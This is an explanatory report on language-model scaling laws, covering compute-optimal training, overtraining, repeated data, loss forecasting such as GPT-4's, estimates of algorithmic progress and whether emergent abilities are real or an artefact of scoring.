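The refit is consistent with the first two methods and with Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, which became a common rule of thumb. But at 10²⁶ FLOP and above, it is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

The wrong split raises the loss only slightly, because the loss curve is almost flat near its minimum. By the refitted formula, a model with 32 billion parameters trained on 3.0 trillion tokens would have a loss of 1.981, against 1.974 for the best split. A developer who trained that model would waste about a fifth of the compute. The flatness also makes the best split hard to locate, since many pairs of model size and data give nearly the same loss.

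The choice of formula adds further uncertainty. The Skaling law of Videau and colleagues raises the sum of the size and data terms to a power. This leaves the equations for the optimal split unchanged, because the split that minimises the sum also minimises any positive power of it. But the exponent changes the fitted constants, and by the scale of the largest training runs, the laws with and without it recommend tokens per parameter that differ by a factor of 100.

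### Training past the optimum

The compute-optimal split minimises loss for a given training budget and ignores the cost of using the model afterwards. Each token a model reads or writes in use takes about 2N operations, so a smaller model is cheaper for as long as people use it. By the refitted formula, these three models would all have the same loss:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Computation per token in use (FLOP) |
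|---|---|---|---|
| 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 5.8 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| 36 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.3 × 10²³ | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| 18 billion | 24 trillion | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10¹⁰ |

Halving the model's size while keeping the same loss adds 26% to the training compute but halves the compute needed to run it, so it saves compute overall once users have processed about 2 trillion tokens. Halving it again takes seven times as much training text as the half-size model needed. Below about 11 billion parameters, no amount of text would be enough to match the largest model in the table, because the size term alone would exceed that model's excess loss.

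Developers call this overtraining, although it does the model no harm. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a deliberate way to get a small model that is cheap to run. The European Commission's example model, with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, has about 870 tokens per parameter, more than 40 times the Chinchilla ratio. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) calculated that a developer expecting about a billion requests should train a smaller model for longer than the Chinchilla rule recommends. They also trained 47 models and found that quality kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. However, formulas fitted only at ordinary ratios overestimated the benefit of extra text at extreme ratios, so the 18-billion-parameter model above might need more than 24 trillion tokens.

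Loss still scales predictably when models are overtrained. In *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) trained 104 models with 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. At any fixed ratio, the excess loss fell as a power law of compute. The exponent was about the same for every ratio, and only the multiplier changed. This let them predict the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 900 billion training tokens from runs that used 300 times less compute.

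The case for small models becomes stronger if users let a model try a problem many times. A 1-billion-parameter model can make 70 attempts with the computation that a 70-billion-parameter model uses for one. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, included these attempts in the budget and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The best models were then much smaller than the Chinchilla rule recommends and trained on more data for their size. Their advantage survived fine-tuning on example answers, even though such overtrained models were harder to fine-tune. All the models in the experiments had fewer than 1 billion parameters and worked on simple tasks, so the forecasts for large training runs are tentative. Counting a problem as solved after any success also makes most sense when someone can check the answers.

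### Repeated and scarce data

The Hoffmann formula assumes that every training token is new. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that a compute-optimal model with a trillion parameters would need 21 trillion tokens. Fields such as mathematics and less common languages have far less good text than that, so developers repeat data. A model that makes R passes, or epochs, through a dataset of U unique tokens trains on D = R × U tokens.

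In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues proposed replacing D with a smaller effective amount of data, in which each further repeat counts for less. They found that training on the same text for up to about four epochs was nearly as good as training on fresh text. Their formula cannot describe a loss that rises with more repetition. This happens when a model overfits, or learns details of its training text that do not carry over to other text.

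Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, published a formula in May 2026 that adds a penalty for overfitting. Its simplest version is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(R × U)^β + P × (R − 1) × N/U

Repeated tokens still reduce the data term, but each extra epoch also adds a penalty, which is larger for large models and small datasets. With a single epoch, the penalty is zero and the formula is the same as the original. In a more detailed version, which fitted the training runs best, each extra epoch adds a larger penalty than the one before.

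Lovelace and colleagues then trained the model that each formula recommends. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the results were:

| Formula | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, treating repeats as new text | 0.70 billion | 10 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 0.95 billion | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

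All three models used the same compute and text, but the best had a loss 0.14 lower than the worst. The penalty also depends on the training method. Strong weight decay, which keeps parameter values small, reduced it by about 70%.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated tokens by comparing each run on repeated text with runs on fresh text. A token in a second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 new tokens. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of new ones, on average, after about 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 epochs, where D/N is the number of tokens per parameter. That is between five and six epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300. With 500 million unique tokens, they predicted that the loss would stop improving at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. Lovelace and colleagues did better with far larger models on the same number of unique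 tokens, but their models had less than 5 tokens per parameter, the lowest ratio that Chai and Xiong considered.

The order of the data also affects the loss. When Chai and Xiong repeated each portion of the text several times before moving on to the next, the loss rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte, even though the model size, the unique text and the number of repeats stayed the same.

If a developer can buy more data, the best split also depends on the data's price. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) developed another formula with an overfitting term and used it to divide a fixed budget between data and compute. In their example, whose constants are partly invented, if data is free, the best model has 5.2 billion parameters and trains on 320 billion tokens once. If data costs as much as expert work, the best model has only 210 million parameters and trains on 860 million tokens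 about 1,250 times. Lovelace and colleagues recommend larger models and fewer epochs because they instead ask how to spend more compute on a dataset that cannot grow.

### Comparing models by their training compute

Testers cannot infer a model's loss from its training compute alone. Gopher and Chinchilla used about the same compute, yet Chinchilla scored 23 percentage points higher on TruthfulQA. According to the refitted formula, a model with a better split between model size and data could have reached Gopher's loss with about half the compute.

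Models with the same loss can also differ widely in training compute. The 18-billion-parameter model in the earlier table has the same predicted loss as the 72-billion-parameter one but needs 4.5 times as much compute. A rule that required tests above 10²⁴ FLOP would cover only the smaller model, while a rule based on parameter count could cover only the larger.

Compute is a better guide when the models have similar data, training methods and numbers of tokens per parameter. To compare a new model with an earlier one, a tester therefore needs to know the new model's parameter count, how many tokens it was trained on and how many of those were unique, or else its loss on a text that both developers use. A small model may need the same tests as a much larger predecessor, and perhaps more attempts at each task, because an attacker can run it more often for the same money.

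## Predicting the loss of a larger training run

To forecast a large model's loss, a developer trains much smaller models in pilot runs and fits a curve to their losses. The pilot runs use the same network design, mixture of training text, tokenizer and held-out text as the large run, so that only the scale changes. Each pilot run also needs a nearly optimal split of compute between model size and data, or the curve will describe the losses of badly planned runs.

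### Making a forecast

Suppose that a developer trains four pilots and measures these invented losses:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 3.955 | |
| 10¹⁹ | 3.296 | 0.659 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.830 | 0.466 |
| 10²¹ | 2.500 | 0.330 |

The usual formula is L = E + a × C^(−b), where L is the loss, C is compute, E is the irreducible loss, and a and b are constants. Each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by a fixed fraction of the reduction from the previous tenfold increase.

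The developer first sets aside the largest pilot and fits the formula to the other three. The second drop in loss is 0.71 times the first, so the formula predicts a third drop of about 0.330, to a loss of 2.500. The largest pilot did reach 2.500, so the formula correctly predicted the loss of a run it was not fitted to.

The developer then refits the curve to all four runs and gets an exponent b of 0.15. Because the drops in loss keep shrinking by the same factor, the remaining drops add up to 0.80, which gives an estimated irreducible loss of 1.70. For a planned run of 10²⁵ FLOP, with 10,000 times the compute of the largest pilot, the forecast loss is 1.70 + 0.80 × 10,000^(−0.15), or 1.90.

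In practice, two runs that differ only in their random starting values end with slightly different losses. Zhao and Ren's *Foundations of the Scaling Law* suggests repeating pilots with different random seeds and looking for a pattern in the errors. If the larger pilots all lie above the curve, for example, the slope or the floor may be changing.

### The GPT-4 forecasts

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known forecast of this kind. A run as large as GPT-4's was too expensive to repeat with different settings, so the company built training methods that behaved predictably as models grew. It then fitted the formula above to smaller models trained in the same way, each using at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after the large run began, without partial results from that run. It measured loss on its own codebase, which was not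 in the training data. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the fitted curve.

OpenAI also tried to forecast something closer to a skill. HumanEval is a set of programming problems in Python, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. The company expected the average negative logarithm of the pass rate to fall as a power law of compute:

average of −ln(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

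Suppose a small model has a pass rate of 10% on every problem, so the average negative natural log of the pass rate is 2.3. If each tenfold increase in compute halves that average, the pass rate rises to 32%, then 56%, then 75%. A developer can therefore forecast a high pass rate from models that usually fail, provided they sometimes succeed.

The method cannot use a problem that a small model never solves, because the logarithm of zero is undefined, and very low pass rates take a huge number of attempts to measure. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems for this reason and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, based on how smaller models had done. It made its forecasts from models trained with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute and recorded the forecasts before GPT-4 finished training. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and the others were almost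 as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. In 2025, *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* applied the same idea to pass rates over several attempts.

Simple extrapolation from earlier models would have wrongly predicted a poor score for GPT-4 on a task called Hindsight Neglect. In this task, the model has to judge whether a bet was a good decision given the odds, even when the result was unlucky. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse because they more often judged the bet by its result. GPT-4 reversed this trend and did far better. The task came from a contest that collected examples of performance getting worse with scale, so it was not typical, but nothing in the earlier scores indicated where the trend would reverse.

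These forecasts are good evidence that loss can be predictable across a factor of 10,000 in compute, but weaker evidence about how often such forecasts succeed. OpenAI published a graph of the loss forecast without giving the size of the error, and did not report how many other forecasts it had made. It also withheld GPT-4's size, training compute and data, so outsiders could not repeat the work. The pass-rate forecasts excluded problems that smaller models cannot solve at all, which are the ones that matter most to someone testing for new dangers. OpenAI said that forecasting capabilities was important for safety, and that it planned to record more such forecasts before future training runs.

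### How error grows with distance

Zhao and Ren point out that uncertainty in the exponent matters more the further a forecast extends beyond the pilots. The table continues the invented example. The third column shows the range of forecasts for exponents from 0.14 to 0.16. The last column uses a different curve, with an irreducible loss of 1.50 and an exponent of 0.13.

| Compute, as a multiple of the largest pilot | Forecast loss | Range for exponents of 0.14 to 0.16 | Forecast with a floor of 1.50 |
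|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.500 | 2.500 | 2.500 |
| 10 | 2.266 | 2.253 to 2.280 | 2.241 |
| 100 | 2.101 | 2.083 to 2.120 | 2.050 |
| 1,000 | 1.984 | 1.965 to 2.004 | 1.907 |
| 10,000 | 1.901 | 1.883 to 1.920 | 1.802 |

The uncertainty in the exponent changes the predicted excess loss by about 2% in either direction at ten times the compute of the largest pilot, and by about 10% at 10,000 times. The 10% change is only 1% of the total loss, but it means that reaching a loss of 1.901 could take anywhere from 5,600 to 19,300 times the compute of the largest pilot.

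Uncertainty about the floor harms the forecast more. Across the pilots' range, the curve with a floor of 1.50 stays within 1% of the original, so a little noise could hide the difference. At 10,000 times the compute of the largest pilot, its forecast is lower by 0.10, or 5%. On the original curve, a developer would need about 90 times more compute to lower the loss by that much. A forecast with a small percentage error in the loss can therefore be badly wrong about how far a model has advanced.

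Lourie and colleagues saw this problem in real measurements. They fitted several scaling laws independently, each to four model sizes between 4 and 34 million parameters, with 128 training runs per size. The laws agreed well near those sizes but diverged at larger ones, because their estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely.

Assumptions about irreducible loss can change which of two designs looks better. Transformers contain normalisation layers, which keep the numbers passing through the network within a stable range, and a developer can put them before or after each main block. When Lourie and colleagues gave each design its own irreducible loss, they predicted that normalisation after the block would overtake normalisation before it at sizes far beyond any they had trained, but this never happened when they assumed the same irreducible loss for both. They preferred normalisation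 before the block, partly because it did better at the sizes they had measured and was easier to tune.

### Tuning the small models

A model's loss also depends on its hyperparameters, settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. A scaling law describes the best loss a model can reach at each scale, so a badly tuned pilot run gives a misleading data point.

Lourie and colleagues needed 256 combinations of settings at each model size to get an accurate scaling law. Four or 16 combinations were too few, and with 64 the law was visible but extrapolated poorly. They checked their choices on models of 67 and 134 million parameters and kept a model of 268 million for the final test.

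Good settings are rarer in small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have about a 28% chance of finding at least one such combination for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger. Too little tuning makes the small models look worse than they are, which can make the curve too steep and the forecast for a large model too optimistic.

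Lowering the learning rate towards the end of each run reduced the squared error on the final test by 98%, while tuning the settings separately for each combination of model size and data reduced it by 50%.

This much tuning is practical because the models are so small. If data grow in proportion to model size, one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million, or about 65,000 with 4 million. The model in the final test had about eight times as many parameters as the largest one in the fit, and roughly 60 times the compute. That is a useful extrapolation, though far short of the 10,000-fold jump to GPT-4. Lourie and colleagues still advise against choosing a design purely by extrapolating its loss.

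### Changes that move the curve

A fitted curve applies only to the training method that produced it. According to Zhao and Ren, changing the data distribution or the training procedure can change both the slope and the irreducible loss. The simplest kind of improvement reduces the compute needed by the same proportion at every scale, so the new curve runs parallel to the old one on logarithmic axes. A developer can measure this reduction in small runs and expect about the same proportion in a large one.

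In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for this pattern by removing improvements from small transformers and measuring how much more compute the models then needed. Most individual changes, such as a better optimiser or a different way of encoding word order, reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The scaling curves of a modern transformer and one without four of the main improvements since 2017 had almost the same slope.

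The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the measured gains from all the changes since the older LSTM networks gives a predicted saving of 21.7 times, but the changes together saved 7.9 times.

Switching from LSTMs to transformers changed the slope of the scaling curve. Gundlach and colleagues found that the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a relatively high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. They extended the curves to the largest training runs of 2017 and estimated a factor of about 77.

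Small tests can mislead when a new method changes the slope. In the invented example, suppose a new method has 10% more excess loss than the old one at the scale of the largest pilot, but an exponent of 0.18 instead of 0.15. The new method needs 1.7 times as much compute to match the old one at that scale. It becomes better beyond 24 times the pilot's compute, and at 10,000 times it needs about a third of the compute to reach the old method's loss. The reverse also happens. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good in small runs and disappoint in large ones.

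The slope can also change while the method stays the same. In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), Caballero and colleagues proposed a formula for curves made of several power laws joined together. With one break, it can be written as:

L = E + a × C^(−b) × (1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−c × f)

Here d is the amount of compute at which the curve bends. The exponent is b well below d and b + c well above it. The constant f controls how gradual the change is. When c is zero, this is the ordinary formula.

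A developer can fit the bend if it is gradual or lies within the range of the pilots. A sharp bend beyond the largest pilot does not show up in the pilot data, and running more pilots of the same sizes would not reveal it. Suppose that in the invented example the exponent drops from 0.15 to 0.10 at 100 times the largest pilot. The loss at 10,000 times the largest pilot is then 1.95 instead of 1.90, although all four pilots still fit the original curve perfectly.

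Extrapolating trends over time is even riskier, because those trends combine larger budgets with new methods. A forecast based on OpenAI's losses from 2022 through 2025 would have missed the sharp acceleration in 2026 that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham describe.

### Effective compute

Effective compute is the amount of compute that an older reference method would have needed to match a model's result. It is used to compare models trained by different methods. Dividing it by the compute actually used gives the efficiency gain.

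If a newer method reached a loss of 2.101 with 2 × 10²² FLOP, its estimated efficiency gain over the method used in the four pilots would depend on which curve was used. Under the original curve, the pilots' method would need 10²³ FLOP, or 100 times the largest pilot, to reach the same loss. The new model's effective compute would therefore be 10²³ FLOP, a fivefold efficiency gain. Under the curve with a floor of 1.50, the pilots' method would need only about 5 × 10²² FLOP, so the estimated gain would be 2.5.

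The most direct way to measure the gain is to train both methods at several scales and compare the compute they need to reach the same loss. Both methods must use the same tokenizer and held-out text. If the slopes differ, the gain depends on scale, as with the growing gap between LSTMs and transformers. An effective-compute figure then needs a stated reference method and scale.

Outsiders can rarely run this experiment on leading models, so most estimates rely on published models and benchmark scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes progress in two ways, as the fall in compute needed for a given capability and as the rise in capability for a given amount of compute. To estimate the first, a researcher can choose a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and fit a line to the compute they used over time. Alternatively,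 the researcher can use a statistical model to estimate the effects of compute and release date together.

Both methods depend on sparse data. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and comparing two models released close together can produce an absurd result. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain in efficiency were repeated every month, it would compound to more than 200 million times in a year.

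### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Researchers usually call the growth in efficiency algorithmic progress, although better data account for part of it. An early estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) covered only pretraining. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) later made another estimate that included some gains from post-training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit organisation, fits a line at each level of capability and takes a weighted average of the slopes. The table compares these estimates, using the ranges that Epoch AI collected:

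| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, statistical model | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct comparison of models | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| MIRI, median of the lines | 16× | |
| MIRI, weighted average of the lines | about 60× | |

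MIRI's results differ by nearly a factor of four depending only on how the lines are combined. Their author's overall guess is 20× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 200×. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, compares three sources that agree on about 3× to 4×, including a guess by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei. Ho's best guess is 10× for all training, including post-training, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×, though he adds that the figure might change from day to day.

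Some of the uncertainty comes from assumptions that the ranges don't account for. One of Ho's models assumed that all developers were equally efficient at any given time, which is clearly false. Whitfill argued that correcting this could change the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine. Models trained on the output of larger models also look unusually efficient, because researchers normally leave out the compute used to train the larger model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of its training compute. Whoever trains the copy does need less compute, but this doesn't show that the same method could train a better leading model with less compute.

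Gundlach and colleagues raise a more basic objection. The 2024 estimate implied that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small models, Gundlach's team could account for a gain of less than 100 times, even after adding innovations they had not tested. When they extrapolated their curves to the amounts of compute used in 2023, the total rose to 3,360 times. Most of that gain came from replacing LSTMs with transformers and from the better balance between model size and data that followed Chinchilla. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, so methods would appear to improve every year even if only compute increased. Much of that apparent progress would disappear if the baseline were an early transformer instead of an LSTM.

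This explanation depends on a very long extrapolation. The experiments used networks with fewer than 30 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the curves are extended about five orders of magnitude of compute beyond the tests. The work also relies on other studies for the effect of better data, which Ho believes was a large part of recent progress. It casts more doubt on the idea that new algorithms arrive steadily than on the idea that leading models have become much more efficient.

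This uncertainty matters when someone uses effective compute to judge how quickly models are advancing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the training compute of the largest models grows about 5× a year. Combined with Ho's range for efficiency, this means effective compute would grow 10× to 250× a year, and a fourfold increase would take about seven months at the slow end and three months at the fast end. All these estimates predate most of the 2026 acceleration in OpenAI's loss.

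### Forecasting after a change of method

A developer can usually trust a loss forecast when the planned model uses the same method and data as well-tuned pilot runs and perhaps 10 to 100 times the compute of the largest pilot. Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, still recommends loss for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). GPT-4 shows that forecasts across much larger increases in compute can succeed, but a developer relying on one should allow for an unknown floor on the loss and for the possibility that the scaling curve bends beyond the range of the pilots.

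A developer who changes the architecture or data mixture has to train new pilot models at several well-separated scales, because a single small comparison shows how much compute the change saves at that scale but not whether it alters the slope of the scaling curve. Before those runs are done, multiplying the planned compute by an industry-wide rate of algorithmic progress gives only a rough guess, because that rate is an average over other developers' methods. A safety tester who receives a loss forecast should ask how large the biggest pilot was and what has changed since, and should measure the loss again during training.

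## Why a skill can appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly

Loss is an average over all the tokens in a text, so even an accurate forecast of it can miss a large change in one skill. Suppose that one token in 100,000 depends on carrying digits in long addition, and that a model's loss on those tokens drops from 5 to 0.5 when it learns to carry. The average loss falls by only 0.000045, too little to notice on a scaling curve, but the model's score on a test of long addition could go from almost zero to almost perfect.

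Researchers agree that test scores sometimes jump as models grow. They disagree about how often the models themselves change suddenly, and how often the scoring makes a gradual change look sudden.

### The claim of emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph of scores against training compute, the line stays flat near the level of random guessing and then rises well above it, so extending the flat part would not predict the rise.

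One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP (13 billion parameters). Google's LaMDA models improved at about 10²³ FLOP (68 billion parameters).

Another example is Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance, even at about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-3's developers thought the model's design might be the cause and suggested a network that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change, using 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

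Techniques for using models can show the same pattern. In one set of tests, asking a model to write out its intermediate steps began to help only at about 10²³ FLOP. A tester who saw no benefit on a small model might wrongly leave the technique out when testing a larger one. Wei and colleagues warned that risks could emerge in the same way as useful abilities.

### The metric argument

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered another explanation. If the loss on each token of an answer falls smoothly as models grow, the probability p of getting a token right rises smoothly too, since p = e^(−loss). But many tests give credit only if every token is right. For an answer of T tokens, if errors are independent:

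exact-match score ≈ p^T

With 20 tokens, the formula gives:

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 4 | about 1% |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 2 | about 12% |
| 0.98 | 0.020 | 0.4 | about 67% |

A researcher who looked only at the last column would see a model that can hardly do the task, followed by one that usually succeeds, but the third column shows steady progress.

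Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. For answers of four or five digits, exact-match scores jumped as the models got larger. They then rescored the same outputs by counting the tokens that needed to be added, deleted or replaced to correct them, and the scores improved smoothly. They also added test questions and found that even the smaller models beat chance. With too few questions, a low success rate looks the same as zero.

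They then looked at BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of its reported emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives one point for the right answer and none otherwise. That share depends partly on how often BIG-bench uses those metrics, although it scores many tasks in several ways. The team also created a jump on purpose. They trained small networks to reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.

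### What a tester can do with a smooth measure

The metric argument explains many published curves, but someone testing for dangerous capabilities cares whether a model can complete the whole task. A program that breaks into a computer usually has to work from beginning to end. If the success rate rises from 1% to 67%, an attacker gains a usable tool, even if the accuracy on each token improved smoothly.

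The smooth measure gives a warning only if testers record it and know how it relates to success. The formula p^T is a rough guide because it assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is not true in practice. Suppose a model gets 90% of tokens right in answers of 20 tokens. If every answer contains exactly two errors, the exact-match score is zero. If all the errors fall in one answer out of ten, the score is 90%. The formula's 12% lies between the two, and only measurements on real models can show which figure is closest to the actual score.

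Many dangerous tasks also have no single correct answer to compare with the model's output token by token. There may be dozens of ways to break into a network, so a tester would have to define partial progress before measuring it.

More attempts help but may not be enough. If a model fails all of 100 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be about 3%. In the 20-token example, a 3% success rate would mean getting about 84% of tokens right. A later model that got 98% right would succeed two times out of three.

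### Thresholds in the loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted test scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text with the same tokenizer. On 12 sets of test questions, models with the same loss had about the same scores, regardless of size or number of training tokens.

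On eight of the tests, including general knowledge and reading comprehension, scores improved steadily from the start. The other four were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exams called C-Eval, the math word problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of those problems. Scores on these four stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to rise.

To check whether the scoring had caused the flat stretch, Du and colleagues rescored the two sets of exams with continuous measures. The probability of the right answer also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities given to all the options, improved earlier, but a model can improve this score without knowing more, just by becoming less overconfident. With four options, a model that picks one at random with complete confidence averages 1.5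 (lower is better), while one that gives each option a probability of 25% scores 0.75. No model they tested beat 0.75 before the loss reached the threshold.

This weakens one piece of evidence for the metric argument. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found that jumps in LaMDA's multiple-choice scores disappeared under the Brier score, but a smooth Brier curve shows growing skill only where the score is better than guessing would produce. The evidence for a threshold in mathematics is weaker, because Du and colleagues scored those problems by exact match.

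A developer can fail to predict a skill with this kind of threshold even when the scaling law is correct. In the invented example from the previous section, the four pilot runs had losses from 3.955 to 2.500. If a skill appeared only below 2.2, all four pilots would score at chance on it. The developer could calculate that the loss would reach 2.2 at about 23 times the compute of the largest pilot, but couldn't tell from the pilots' scores that a skill would appear there.

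The 2.2 figure applies only to that text and tokenizer. Du and colleagues also note that larger models may have no further thresholds, and that fine-tuning on instructions can improve scores on tests such as MMLU and GSM8K. A threshold measured in base models may therefore be wrong for post-trained models.

### Chance differences between training runs

Most scaling studies train one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead repeated the same training with many random seeds, which set a network's starting values and the order of its data. In one experiment, they trained 200 small transformers at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

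At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that could not. The share of successful runs grew gradually with model size, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. Suppose 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of runs succeed at five increasing sizes. A researcher who trains one model at each size might see two failures followed by three successes and conclude that the third size is a threshold. Repeating the experiment with other random seeds could put the apparent threshold at a different size.

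The networks also had to reach a real minimum size to succeed. Successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer, but most runs at those sizes still failed.

The team found similar clusters in a language model. They randomised the last attention layer and the output layer of the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, then trained it further on news mixed with MMLU questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format. With 10%, some runs still scored near zero, while others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. A 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored about 25% or more on the 10% mixture. The runs also formed clusters when the team measured loss on the MMLU answers, but not when they measured training loss. This is good evidence that chance can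 decide whether a model acquires a skill, but much of the difference here was in learning the answer format. Randomising two layers may also be a poor substitute for repeating a whole pretraining run.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined the insides of models when a skill suddenly appeared. They followed ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence of numbers it had seen once. The probability it gave the right token stayed very low and then shot up between two saved copies of the model, at a different time in each run. Larger models learned the task earlier on average. All ten models learned it at 160 million and at 410 million parameters, but some smaller models never did.

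The jump came when certain attention heads learned which earlier tokens to use. Some began to attend to the previous token and others to the number they needed to copy. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump into the model saved just before it, which closed most of the performance gap. The metric argument cannot explain this case, because probability is a continuous measure and the intervention changed the model's internal computation. But these were very simple skills in very small models.

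A developer usually trains only one model at the largest scale. If a smaller version fails a test, the tester cannot tell whether the skill requires more scale or that run was unlucky. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes an attempt to predict when skills will suddenly appear during training, but developers still need to test the finished model.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

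Multiple-choice questions have very short answers, so the 20-token argument does not apply to them. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found a different problem. They studied five families of models on twelve benchmarks and measured how closely each question's score followed training compute at every stage of the calculation:

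1. The calculation starts with the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, out of everything it could write. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, this had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions.
2. Taking the exponential turns the logarithm into a probability. This keeps the models in the same order, so a correlation based on rank does not change.
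3. Dividing by the total probability of all the listed answers gives the right answer's share. Only about 40% of questions now had a correlation above 0.75.
4. Accuracy gives one point if the right answer has the largest share and zero otherwise. The correlations fell again.

Most of the damage occurs in the third step, where the wrong answers enter the calculation. The following invented example shows three models answering one question with four options:

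| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Natural logarithm of that probability | −3.91 | −2.81 | −1.90 |
| Probability of the likeliest wrong answer | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Probability of the other two, in total | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Share of the right answer | 50% | 30% | 60% |
| Brier score, if the other two are equal | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
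| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The probability of the right answer rises at each size, but the medium model gets the question wrong because the probability of one tempting wrong answer rose even more. A developer who had perfectly forecast the right answer's probability still could not predict whether the model would answer correctly. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 is correct if the three wrong answers have 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them has 0.6.

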